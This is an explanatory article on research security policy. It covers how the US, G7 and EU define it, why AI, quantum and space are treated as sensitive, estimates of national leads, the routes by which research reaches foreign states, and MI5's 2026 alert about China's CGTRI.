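# Research security for frontier AI, quantum and space: why these fields are protected from foreign acquisition, and how

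## What research security means

Research security is the set of measures that protect research from theft, covert transfer, interference or misuse by foreign states. Governments, funding agencies, universities and companies are all involved, and the measures range from checking a visiting scientist's employer to requiring a licence to send an instrument abroad. States have kept military secrets for centuries, but policies to protect the open research that universities publish are much newer. The OECD's *Reconfiguring scientific co-operation in a changing geopolitical environment* (2025) reports 27 national policy initiatives on research security in 12 countries in 2018, and more than 250 in 41 countries by 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, takes these counts from a policy database, so better reporting may explain part of the rise.

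### Where the term comes from

The appendix to the White House's *NSPM 33 Implementation Guidance* (January 2022) gives the official US definition of research security, which is "safeguarding the research enterprise against the misappropriation of research and development" where this harms national or economic security. The definition also covers related breaches of research integrity and interference by foreign governments. The National Science Foundation, a large US funder of university science, uses the same definition, according to North Dakota State University's guidance page *Research Security*. Misappropriation means taking something without a right to it, and much of what worries governments does not fit that description.

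The guidance carries out the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. In section 1746 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, quoted on Montana State University's *Federal Guidance* page, Congress had already ordered a working group to protect federally funded research from foreign interference, cyber attacks, theft and espionage, and to write common definitions. NSPM-33 set the policy but did not define "research security".

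The president complained that some foreign governments, including China's, exploit open research environments to avoid the cost and risk of doing the research themselves. NSPM-33 therefore requires applicants for federal grants to disclose their foreign jobs and funding. It also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science support to run a research security programme. Federal employees who take part in research may not join foreign talent programmes, through which states recruit scientists from abroad. These requirements cover research that the US government supports, so they mostly don't apply to a company that pays for its own AI research.

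Other governments shared Washington's concern. Britain launched a campaign called Trusted Research in 2019, according to the G7's *Security and Integrity of the Global Research Ecosystem (SIGRE) Working Group* (2024). The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a working definition of research security in June 2022 (G7, 2022). European Union ministers adopted a common definition on 23 May 2024, as reported in Agence Europe's *Ministers adopt first common European definition of research security*. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) links the term's rise to governments' reaction to China's growing power and to the mobility of Chinese students and scholars.

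The European definition is wider than the American one and applies even when nothing has been stolen. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) defines research security as anticipating and managing three kinds of risk: the "undesirable transfer" of critical knowledge and technology that may affect the Union's security, malign influence on research (such as pressure that makes students censor themselves), and the use of knowledge to suppress fundamental rights.

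Individual countries also use their own terms. Dutch officials speak of knowledge security, and Swedish officials of responsible internationalisation. James, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) interviewed more than 85 people for *European research security*, a study of seven European countries. Several interviewees thought that governments and universities recognised the same problems whatever they called them. That may be true in daily practice, but the wording matters in harder cases.

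### Four things it is not

When a state classifies information, only people with clearance may see it. Much of the research that governments now worry about is unclassified. The OECD points out that the US Department of Defense funds a considerable amount of unclassified university research with obvious military uses. Classified projects keep their own stricter rules under the 2022 guidance, and the White House tells agencies not to impose those rules on fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

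Export control laws require anyone sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad to get a government licence first. US controls also cover releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country (a "deemed export"), but largely exempt fundamental research. A licensing officer checks what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. A university's research security officer also has to ask who pays the partner and what the partner wants from the project, even when the law requires no licence.

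The term "research security" is used in both a narrow and a wide sense. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) treats it as a separate task from export control and investment screening (government review of foreign purchases of domestic companies). The wider sense includes all three because they serve the same purpose.

Ordinary cybersecurity keeps intruders out of computers, whether they are criminals seeking a ransom or foreign intelligence services. The White House makes cybersecurity one of four parts of an institution's research security programme, along with foreign travel security, staff training and, where relevant, export control training. The basic protections on its list include authenticating users and scanning for malicious code, but neither would stop a doctoral student with a valid password from copying files the student is allowed to open.

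Research integrity means honest and verifiable methods, accurate reporting and respect for professional norms. A chemist who invents data breaches it even if no foreign state is involved. Hiding a second salary paid by a foreign university is also a breach, and may be a security problem as well. The G7 governments hold that threats to research security harm research integrity in almost all cases. This is plausible for theft and concealment, but less so when a transfer is open and lawful.

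Interference falls between research integrity and research security, because it can do damage even when nothing is taken. In 2019, Charles University in Prague went through a crisis over the Chinese embassy's covert funding of conferences at its Czech-China Centre. James and colleagues, who describe the case, follow the OECD in reserving "interference" for conduct that is coercive, covert, deceptive or corrupting. Influence is diplomacy conducted openly, though the OECD concedes that the line between the two is not always clear.

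### What there is to protect

Dual-use research has both civilian and military uses. The intended use of a finished product is often clear. Early research is harder to classify, because the scientists may not yet know of any application and because many general-purpose technologies are, according to the OECD, inherently dual-use. Governments have also begun to encourage dual-use research while restricting foreign access to it. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a "dual-use-by-design" approach for much of the EU's next research programme, under which civil projects would consider defence needs from the start. This may bring a project more public money but also more suspicion of its foreign members.

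Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry and pass on by working together, and that publications do not fully convey. An article about a new device will give the design and the measurements, but seldom the number of failed attempts or which fabrication step requires experience. The Council of the European Union explicitly includes know-how in its definition of critical knowledge. The OECD contrasts the well-regulated export controls on chemical, biological and nuclear research with the difficulty of controlling know-how from basic science.

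A partner's civilian status is also less reassuring than it once was. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of directing civilian research and business towards military needs. According to the White House, the policy extends to private commercial activity and even investment by Americans. If that is right, research shared with a civilian partner could still end up in military use. The Council of the European Union treats an "aggressive civil-military fusion strategy" as one sign of a risky partner country, but asks member states to keep their policies country-agnostic, meaning that they should look for risks from any country.

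What a foreign state may acquire goes well beyond documents:

- Results: German authorities arrested a Russian scientist at a German university who had allegedly taken 2,500 euros in cash for information about his research and Europe's Ariane rocket programme.
- Data: hackers attacked research infrastructure at CSIC, Spain's national research council.
- Software: a thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has enough to run the model.
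- Equipment: Sweden's security service has reported Russian espionage that forms part of an effort to get round sanctions on particular technologies.
- Know-how: part-time members of China's Thousand Talents programme often set up a laboratory in China that mirrored their laboratory abroad.
- People: a foreign company hired a scientist to manage its French subsidiary, then used his reputation and contacts to recruit others from the same research centre.
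- Companies: an investor who buys a university spin-off may get its patents and its staff in one purchase.

The OECD describes the mirror laboratories, and the German, Spanish, Swedish and French cases come from James and colleagues. Many of their interviewees were wary of discussing concrete examples, so the team turned to government and press reports. The cases show the range of the problem but give little indication of how common any part of it is.

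### Lawful, concealed and illegal transfer

Only some of these acquisitions break the law. It is legal to read a published paper, hire a graduate or run a joint project whose partners are open about their aims. Theft, hacking and exporting controlled technology without a required licence are illegal.

Concealed transfer lies between them. The arrangement looks proper, but somebody hides its purpose, sponsor or final user. James and colleagues retell an example that France's domestic security service gave in 2023. A foreign military university began a formal partnership in fundamental research. When its access was limited, it used its contacts to start informal collaborations in applied research, which the French scientists did not declare. Concealment can itself be an offence, for instance when a researcher knowingly gives a US funding agency false information.

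The Council of the European Union considers the exploitation of "seemingly bona fide" academic cooperation more common than covert methods, theft and coercion, but gives no figures. If it is right, the police and the courts can deal with only a small part of the problem. Universities and funders must handle the rest, which means judging partners that have broken no rule.

### Openness as source and exposure

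Those judgements are difficult because research depends on the same international exchange that exposes it. Scientists look for the best partners and students, many of whom are abroad. About 2% of scientific papers had authors in more than one country in 1970; by 2023 the share in OECD countries was 27%, according to the OECD. People born abroad made up about 45% of doctorate-level workers in US science and engineering occupations in 2021. A laboratory that excluded them would leak less, but it would also produce less research worth protecting.

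NSPM-33 credits openness with underpinning American scientific leadership, but also presents it as something foreign governments exploit. The G7 governments call openness and security "complementary and mutually reinforcing". This is true of some measures, such as funding disclosure, which helps both honest collaborators and security officers, but not of refusing to admit a student or share a dataset. In the same document, the G7 governments warn that disproportionate measures can discourage fruitful collaboration and lead to racial profiling. The European formula, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", acknowledges the trade-off more clearly, but doesn't specify who decides what is necessary.

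Wagner traces the conflict to two systems linked by funding. Public funders answer to taxpayers and politicians, whose perceptions can shift quickly. Researchers choose partners for their reputation and expertise, and build those ties over many years. In this account, clumsy rules only partly explain the friction between the two, and better drafting would not remove it. The friction persists. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) covered a report that found academics critical of heightened measures.

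### A hard case: the postdoc who goes home

Suppose a foreign postdoctoral researcher spends three years in a university's quantum laboratory, then returns home and joins a military laboratory. The researcher hides nothing, breaks no rules and copies no files. Definitions of research security differ on whether it has failed in this case. The table applies the official definitions to the case. The national definitions can be found in James and colleagues.

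| Definition | Wording that decides the case | Security failure? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (White House) | Misappropriation of research | No |
| G7, 2022 | Any activity with adverse security implications | Arguably yes |
| G7, 2024 | Illegal, non-transparent or clandestine activity | Probably not |
| European Union, 2024 (Council of the European Union), also used by Italy and Spain | Undesirable transfer of critical knowledge, including know-how | Yes, if the skills are critical |
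| Netherlands | Undesirable transfer of sensitive knowledge | Yes, if the skills are sensitive |
| France | Diversion or capture of sensitive expertise | Probably yes |
| Czech Republic | Illegitimate interference | No |
| Sweden | Responsible handling of international relationships | No clear answer |

The American answer would change if the postdoc had concealed a contract with a foreign talent programme, or if the university had released controlled technology without the required licence. American practice is also broader than the American definition. In NSPM-33, the White House tells the State Department to vet foreign students and researchers before they arrive, considering their past employers and intended field of work. Such vetting makes little sense unless officials also care about what a visitor might lawfully learn.

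The Council of the European Union counts any country outside the Union as a third country, so its definition of research security relies on the word "undesirable" to distinguish a Canadian who joins a Canadian defence laboratory from a Russian who joins a Russian one. The Council's stated objective is to manage risk rather than avoid it. A university may therefore do everything the Council recommends and still suffer an undesirable transfer, because it weighed the danger and wrongly judged it small.

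The definition also determines when a host can act. Investigators can look for theft and concealment during a visit or years after it. But nobody can take back a skill once someone has learned it, so a government that regards the transfer itself as the harm has to intervene before the appointment, or at least before the postdoc gets access to the sensitive work. At that point it can only forecast what the applicant will do later, and there are many applicants. In 2021, foreigners made up 48% of doctoral students in the Netherlands and 40% in Britain, according to figures that James and colleagues collected.

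## Why AI, quantum and space are singled out

No host can forecast the career of every applicant in every subject, so governments start by choosing fields. AI, quantum technology and space appear on most of their lists. The reasoning behind the choice amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The field could decide military or economic strength.
2. The protecting country has a lead to lose.
3. Contact with its research would help a rival catch up.
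4. Controls slow the rival at a cost below the loss they avoid.

Officials seldom lay out the argument this way, but its premises are independent. For example, a field may matter greatly to a country that has no lead in it. A country may also have a lead that no visiting scientist could transfer abroad. Anyone who wants to restrict research therefore has to make the case for each field, and often for each technology.

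### What governments list

The fullest recent American statement is the National Security Science and Technology Strategy, which the White House published in August 2026. An appendix lists 14 critical and emerging technologies, the US government's term for technologies that are or may become critically important to national security. AI, quantum information and space each have an entry, as do biotechnology and semiconductors. The list also covers advanced materials, nuclear energy, hypersonic missiles and sensing. The White House says it leaves out some technologies that are important to security, but it still covers most advanced engineering.

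Fourteen areas are too many to serve as priorities, and the main text ranks them. For the battlefield, the White House singles out undersea warfare, space, and AI with autonomy. It wants "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, from very low orbits out to the region around the Moon. For military AI it asks for "competitive advantage", which is a lower bar. It then names 12 technologies that American forces need to stay ahead. Of the 14 areas, only quantum and biotechnology are missing from that list. Biotechnology appears instead under homeland defence, because of biological weapons.

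Quantum technologies use the physics of individual atoms, electrons and particles of light for computing, measurement and communication. The strategy places them mainly in another group, the "potentially transformative" technologies, alongside AI and biotechnology. The White House admits that this group's security implications and timing remain uncertain. A table in Appendix B, which matches each technology to military and homeland needs, gives quantum four marks in brackets, meaning that those uses have yet to emerge.

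The European Union published its list earlier and explained its reasons more openly. The *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) applies three criteria: whether a technology could transform other sectors, whether it is dual-use, and whether it could be misused to violate human rights. Its annex, the *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), is roughly in order of likely risk. The first four entries are semiconductors, AI, quantum and biotechnology, which the European Commission considered highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks. Space and propulsion share the seventh entry.

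The three criteria do not cover whether Europe is ahead. The Commission left that to a later risk assessment, in which member states were to map the Union's position in each technology. A place on the European list is therefore evidence for the first premise but little evidence for the second. The Commission also warned against drawing conclusions about particular controls at that stage.

The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research Areas*, which Canada uses in deciding what research to fund, lists 11 areas alphabetically, without ranking them. The list applies to projects that advance a technology and excludes the use of tools that are already widespread, so a biologist who sorts images with off-the-shelf AI software isn't doing sensitive AI research. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology List* has the same 11 headings but covers technologies with national security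 implications more generally.

| Field | United States, 2026 | European Union, 2023 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Battlefield priority; potentially transformative | 2nd of 10, in the top four | Own entry, with big data |
| Quantum | Potentially transformative; not among the 12 battlefield technologies | 3rd, in the top four | Own entry |
| Space | Battlefield priority | 7th | Own entry, with aerospace |
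| Biotechnology | Potentially transformative; homeland defence | 4th, in the top four | Own entry, as life science |
| Semiconductors | Among the 12 battlefield technologies | 1st, in the top four | Split between digital infrastructure and manufacturing |

AI, quantum and space are not a natural group. Biotechnology and semiconductors often rank as high as any of them, and in Europe both rank above space. A more common trio seems to be AI, quantum and biotechnology. The White House calls those three potentially transformative, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) gives AI, quantum computing and genetic engineering as its examples of transformational research. The White House also names AI, quantum and space together, without biotechnology or semiconductors, in a passage about school science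 lessons.

The three fields differ enough that an argument for protecting one may well fail for another. An AI model is a file that a thief can copy in full. Much of quantum research is laboratory skill with an uncertain payoff. Space is an established military domain that involves a lot of hardware.

### Strategic weight

Space passes the first test most easily. Armed forces already depend on satellites for communication, navigation and warning of missile launches, and losing them in a war would have immediate effects. It is less clear how much of this strength depends on new research. The space entry on the White House's priority list only loosely matches what matters to the military. It includes reusable launch and propulsion, but also crewed spaceflight and biotechnology for use in space, and it seems unlikely that either of those would decide a war. The list puts some militarily important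 work under other headings, with satellite navigation under positioning and timing, and missiles under hypersonics.

The case for AI combines present uses with a forecast. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The White House also expects that approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

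Having a model does not by itself make a country stronger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met the group's standards, and results were weakest on open-ended tasks that needed judgement. Economic strength may depend more on how well a country's firms and ministries reorganise around AI than on who trained the best model a few months earlier. The Firefox test also complicates the case for protection. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and it was well behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If such a model can already do such damage, keeping frontier models secret doesn't prevent it.

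Of the three fields, quantum has the weakest case for being singled out on present evidence. *国际观察丨全球量子计算研究进入关键跨越期* (张 and 沈, 2026), a commentary for China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the most advanced quantum computers as extremely expensive, very hard to build and still without practical use. The European Commission put quantum third on its list, even though it conceded in 2023 that nobody could yet fully assess the technology's impact.

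The White House argues that leading in an uncertain technology lowers the chance that a breakthrough, such as a machine able to break today's codes, happens first elsewhere and comes as a surprise. That is reasonable, and the breakthrough may not be far off. 张 and 沈 quote the head of Google's quantum computing division as aiming for an error-tolerant machine that does valuable industrial work by the end of 2029. This argument supports spending on quantum research, but it supports closing the research off only if openness would let a rival get there first.

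### Who is ahead

Broad rankings differ on which country leads. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, scores countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum. NBC DFW reported that the United States came first in all five, with its narrowest lead over China in biotechnology. But the *Critical Technology Tracker* (2023), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, put China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies. In a later count, cited in MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race*, China led in 57 of 64 technologies from 2019 to 2023. The United States had led in 60 of the 64 from 2003 to 2007.

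Much of the disagreement comes from what each institution measures. ASPI counts high-impact research papers, which measures scientific strength and may indicate future capability. The Belfer Center combines several kinds of public and commercial data. A country can publish the best papers on a technology and still not build it well. The reverse also happens, particularly where companies do the research and publish little of it.

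A more direct measure for AI is how long open-weight models take to match the best proprietary ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading proprietary ones are American, so this delay is a rough measure of the national gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates it by finding the first day that a publicly available proprietary model reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

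This number moves around. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it has widened by a day each day since, as it will until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Other measurements come out longer:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for models released since January 2026.
- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.
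- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gave four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

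The last result suggests that public scores make the followers look closer than they are. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true American lead is therefore probably longer than three months, though most of these estimates still put it under a year. The second premise fails for the United States in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, so Chinese developers lead by about three months.

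The American lead in hardware is much larger, and a country cannot close it by downloading software. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Which country leads in quantum depends on the branch and the measure. DeepTech's *MIT最新量子报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of an annual index from MIT and the consultancy Accenture, puts China ahead in quantum communication research and in patents, and the United States ahead in the influence of its quantum computing research.

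| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum patent applications, 2014 | 1,013 | 613 |
| Quantum patent applications, 2025 | 9,790 | 2,423 |
| Share of quantum computing papers, 2021–2025 | 21.8% | 20.7% |
| Share of the most-cited tenth of those papers | 16.5% | 31.2% |
| h-index of those papers | 56 | 93 |

An h-index of 93 means that 93 papers each have at least 93 citations. Patent counts are a poor guide to technical quality, as DeepTech acknowledges, and the figures for recent years may still change because offices publish applications after a delay of about 18 months. Citation counts are also biased, since researchers tend to cite colleagues they know. Even so, it is fairly clear that the United States leads in quantum computing, though it could lose that lead, and that China leads in quantum communication. Quantum communication sends information in the states of single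 particles so that eavesdropping leaves traces. An American or European laboratory that shuts out Chinese specialists in this field may be turning away people who know more than its own researchers.

The evidence for space is thinner. The Harvard index puts the United States first, and Chronicle India's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* lists space with AI and semiconductors as the sectors where American dominance is most evident. But overall scores hide differences within the sector. The American lead seems real in launch, where reusable rockets have made flights cheap and frequent, and much more doubtful in lunar exploration. China's Chang'e 6 mission brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, and China also runs its own space station and satellite navigation system.

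The second premise means something different for most other governments, because hardly any of them leads a whole field. They stand to lose an advantage in a niche, such as one company's laser or one institute's way of growing crystals. Canada writes of rivals misappropriating its "technological advantages", which fits such niches better than a national lead. A Canadian official therefore has to judge whether a particular laboratory is ahead, and a list of 11 broad areas does not help with that.

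### What a rival gains from contact

The White House's case for the third premise is its complaint that some foreign governments exploit open research. This is surely true to some extent, but it is hard to tell how much a rival gains from contact that it could not get from published papers or its own laboratories.

In AI, ordinary academic contact probably matters less than the secrets of a few companies. If Chinese developers are short of chips more than ideas, talking to American researchers won't help them much, and open publication has already given them most of the ideas. A shortage of chips also makes certain secrets more valuable. A method that halves the computing needed for training is worth more to a developer with few chips, and stealing a finished model's weights avoids the need to train one.

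China's record in space is the best evidence against the premise. US law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, yet China has built a space station and flown lunar missions in the past decade. It might have done so sooner with American help, but there is no way to test this. A rival with money, engineers and patience doesn't need contact with the US to build advanced space systems, at least when it can learn from other countries and has a large missile programme of its own.

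The objection for quantum is that each side learns from the other. 张 and 沈 cite an article in the journal *Science* according to which some goals in quantum technology exceed the capacity of any single team, company or country. They use it to argue against what Chinese commentators call "small yard, high fence", the American policy of guarding a few technologies very tightly. Xinhua has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since China is the country being kept out, but the underlying point still has force. American and Chinese teams have each built quantum machines that outperform ordinary computers on a chosen task, and when two groups are roughly level, a visit may teach the host as much as the guest. The effect on the lead depends on which side learns more, and that could be either one.

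### Counting the loss in months

The size of a leak can be judged by how much time it saves a rival. Suppose a rival would reach a result unaided T months after the leading country does, but instead acquires it after t months. The lead on that result shrinks from T months to t, so the loss is at most T − t months.

The loss is "at most" *T* − *t* because the rival may need time to put the result to work after acquiring it. If that takes *a* months, the loss is *T* − *t* − *a*, and there is no loss once *t* + *a* reaches *T*.

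For AI, using Raschka's figure, T is three months, so a rival that steals a new model's weights one month after training ends gains at most two months. If the model's value lies in cybersecurity, where T is six and a half months, the same theft gains at most five and a half. The delay, a, can be very short, because the thief needs only the weights to run the model on whatever chips it has.

For a hardware example with invented numbers, suppose a rival would need eight years to develop a rocket engine or a quantum device. With T = 96 and a complete set of drawings stolen at t = 24, the loss is at most 72 months. But the rival also needs trained staff and test equipment to use the drawings. If preparing these takes another 36 months, the loss falls to 36 months, which is half the upper bound but still 18 times the two months in the first AI case.

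The AI loss is larger than the calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, three months understates T. Chinese developers reached their present position with the help of published papers and publicly available American models, so they would have needed longer unaided, perhaps much longer, and nobody has observed how long. The observed lag shows only how much of the lead a further leak could erase. Second, theft can be repeated. Copying one model gains a rival a few months once, but the more serious danger is lasting access to a company's systems, which lets a rival copy every model as it appears and have no lag at all.

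A month's lead in AI may also matter more than a month's lead in rocket engines. The best proprietary model scored 31 points higher than Kimi on Raschka's index in early December, and American developers had taken about three months to gain those points. No one knows how much military or economic advantage they represent.

A secret is worth keeping for only T months, because after that the rival has the result anyway. T may be less than a year for an AI technique but may be a decade for hardware that is difficult to build, so slow instruments such as licences and lists suit hardware better.

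### Whether controls repay their cost

The White House promises to protect research without inhibiting researchers' "productivity and agility". It also asserts that NSPM-33, the 2021 memorandum on research security, has made American research more secure. It gives no estimate of what the controls cost or how much loss they have prevented, so the document that relies most on the fourth premise only asserts it.

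Controls can also slow research at home, because researchers wait for approvals or lose good colleagues. If a control delays the rival by d months and the home country's researchers by s months, the lead grows by d − s months. In the AI example, d cannot exceed two months, so a one-month delay at home cancels half of the greatest possible benefit. In the hardware example, a one-month delay matters little against 36 months. This favours AI controls that researchers barely notice, such as better security for the weights, over those that restrict whom they may work with.

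Controls on quantum technology slow research now, but the advantage they protect may be many years away, if it comes at all, and by then engineers may have abandoned the protected design. The controls would also slow research in branches where the United States and Europe are behind. A narrow control on a component that only a few firms can make is far more likely to be worthwhile than general suspicion of quantum physicists.

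The case for controls looks strongest in space, because the hardware takes years to copy and its military use is plain, but even here the White House has doubts about the existing rules. It suggests that further reform of how the United States applies the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles, may be appropriate so that close allies can contribute more. It also wants officials who review foreign investments to consider whether the technology is available abroad. If a rival can buy an equivalent part from a third country, the home supplier loses an order by refusing to sell, and no lead is preserved.

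## How research reaches foreign states

Controls also differ in which leaks they can stop. Export licensing doesn't stop hackers, and better passwords don't prevent a scientist from taking a job abroad. The table groups the main routes by how the knowledge moves.

| Route | What it mainly conveys | Usually legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint projects and laboratories | Tacit knowledge and unpublished results, sometimes equipment | Yes |
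| Research funding | Results, and a say in what researchers study | Yes, if the funder is open about who it is |
| Recruitment and talent programmes | Tacit knowledge | Yes, if the researcher declares the post where rules require it |
| Visiting researchers and students | Tacit knowledge | Yes |
| Employees who take files | Documents, data and code | No |
| Network intrusion | Documents, data and code | No |
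| Purchase of companies | Documents, equipment and the staff's tacit knowledge | Yes, unless a government blocks the sale |

*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) judged that the main practices behind transfers of AI technology to China are not illegal, and that many, possibly most, go unmonitored. *Untangling the Web* (Imbrie and Fedasiuk, 2020) adds that Western intelligence agencies understand many of the routes poorly because they are legal or fall outside the law's reach. AI companies now publish less of their best work than they did in 2019, so theft has probably become more important.

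### Working together, copying and buying

Joint projects transfer the most knowledge when both teams work in the same laboratory, because visitors can see which measurements the hosts repeat and which they discard. Students and visiting researchers pick up the same kind of knowledge, and many later take it back to their home countries.

A talent programme offers scientists abroad a post, usually with a salary and laboratory funding. Full-time recruits leave their old employer, while part-time recruits keep both jobs and can carry know-how between them for years, as in the mirror laboratories that the OECD describes. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* calls talent attraction an underrated part of China's effort. *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (2023), from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, is more cautious and lists transfers of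 tacit knowledge only as a possibility. That caution seems right, since nobody records such transfers.

Joining a talent programme is usually legal, but hiding it can lead to prosecution. In 2021 a US jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal investigators about his part in China's Thousand Talents programme, though prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

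Intelligence services also recruit academics without revealing who they work for. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told vice-chancellors from more than 70 universities that Chinese agents approach staff and students through sites such as LinkedIn and offer them money, according to Newswav's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat*. Someone who accepts may believe the work is ordinary consulting.

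Employees and hackers who steal files get exact copies. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while working at the company. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require copying files.

Buying a company brings its patents, machines and staff, but a smaller deal can also transfer a lot of technology. In 2017 the British engineering firm Smith's Harlow agreed to three technology transfers with a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace, which paid for the first. In a 2022 joint speech with the head of the FBI, the head of MI5 cited the deal as an example of how technology can be transferred without spying.

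Foreign buyers can also obtain research equipment by smuggling it or by giving the seller a false name for its final user. The Jamestown Foundation reports that smuggling is returning as American controls tighten. The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage* describes arrests in Germany in April 2024 over the alleged export of a special laser controlled under European rules.

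### Theft, concealment and co-authorship

The evidence that research has reached a foreign state by these routes is of three kinds, and they support very different conclusions.

- Proven theft: a court has convicted somebody of taking protected information. In 2021 a US court convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets from the American aviation industry. MI5 says that Xu's network targeted aerospace firms in Europe too.
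- Undisclosed ties: a researcher, partner or sponsor has concealed a relationship, as Lieber did. This is good evidence of deceit, but it doesn't establish that anything valuable changed hands.
- Joint publication with a military-linked institute: the authors print their affiliations on the paper, so anyone can collect this evidence. It is also the weakest evidence of harm.

Few cases of theft or concealment become public. In *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, research security specialist Neil Ashdown blames the sensitivities of both governments and universities. He was surprised that the press learned of an incident in April 2024, when Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam, a British university, to make it halt a research project.

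Ashdown also discusses an analysis that found most academics largely satisfied with how they handle security, and took this as a sign that the threat is exaggerated. Ashdown replies that if the government is right about the scale of the threat, it must do more to convince academics. Few cases have been published, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the threat is exaggerated.

### The alert on CGTRI

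On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued an Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also translated as the China Academy of General Technology. It was the first such alert MI5 had published independently, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The institute belongs to a state-owned conglomerate (Times Higher Education, *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities*, 2026). MI5 said that CGTRI has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and that the institute's "primary purpose" is to fund academic research that directly improves the ministry's technical capability for espionage.

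MI5 identified more than 100 UK-linked academics who contributed to projects that the ministry funded through CGTRI. The topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

Press accounts differ on what the academics knew and whether they were paid. Times Higher Education reports that all of them contributed "unknowingly". MI5, as quoted in Muncaster's *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (2026), said only that some may not have known that CGTRI was funding "the Chinese research project they are contributing to". That wording leaves open whether the money went to the British academics or only to their Chinese partners. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says CGTRI gave money to 100 or more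 academics and awards to some.

According to the same summary, MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence. Outsiders can sometimes check who funded a paper. Nine days after the alert, Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, reported finding three papers that CGTRI had funded. But outsiders can't check what the ministry learned from such work, so they have to rely on MI5 for that.

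MI5 strongly advised universities to review any current or planned collaboration with CGTRI immediately, and to check whether the same source funded their other collaborations with Chinese institutions. It also referred them to the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team and its Trusted Research guidance, and suggested independent legal advice. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to university heads asking them to make sure that staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026).

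The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026) explains that section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence for someone to do something they know, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service. Section 17 covers obtaining a material benefit from such a service. Before the alert, an academic could plausibly plead ignorance of CGTRI's connections. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that anyone doing CGTRI-supported research ought now to know about them. Wonkhe also warns that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that it is very hard to trace the ultimate source of a foreign partner's money. Some academics may therefore still be working on CGTRI projects without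 knowing it.

China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and lodged a formal protest. It urged British intelligence to stop undermining educational exchanges and research cooperation. The embassy had dismissed a warning in June about Chinese spies on online job platforms in similar terms, so its denial is weak evidence either way in this case.

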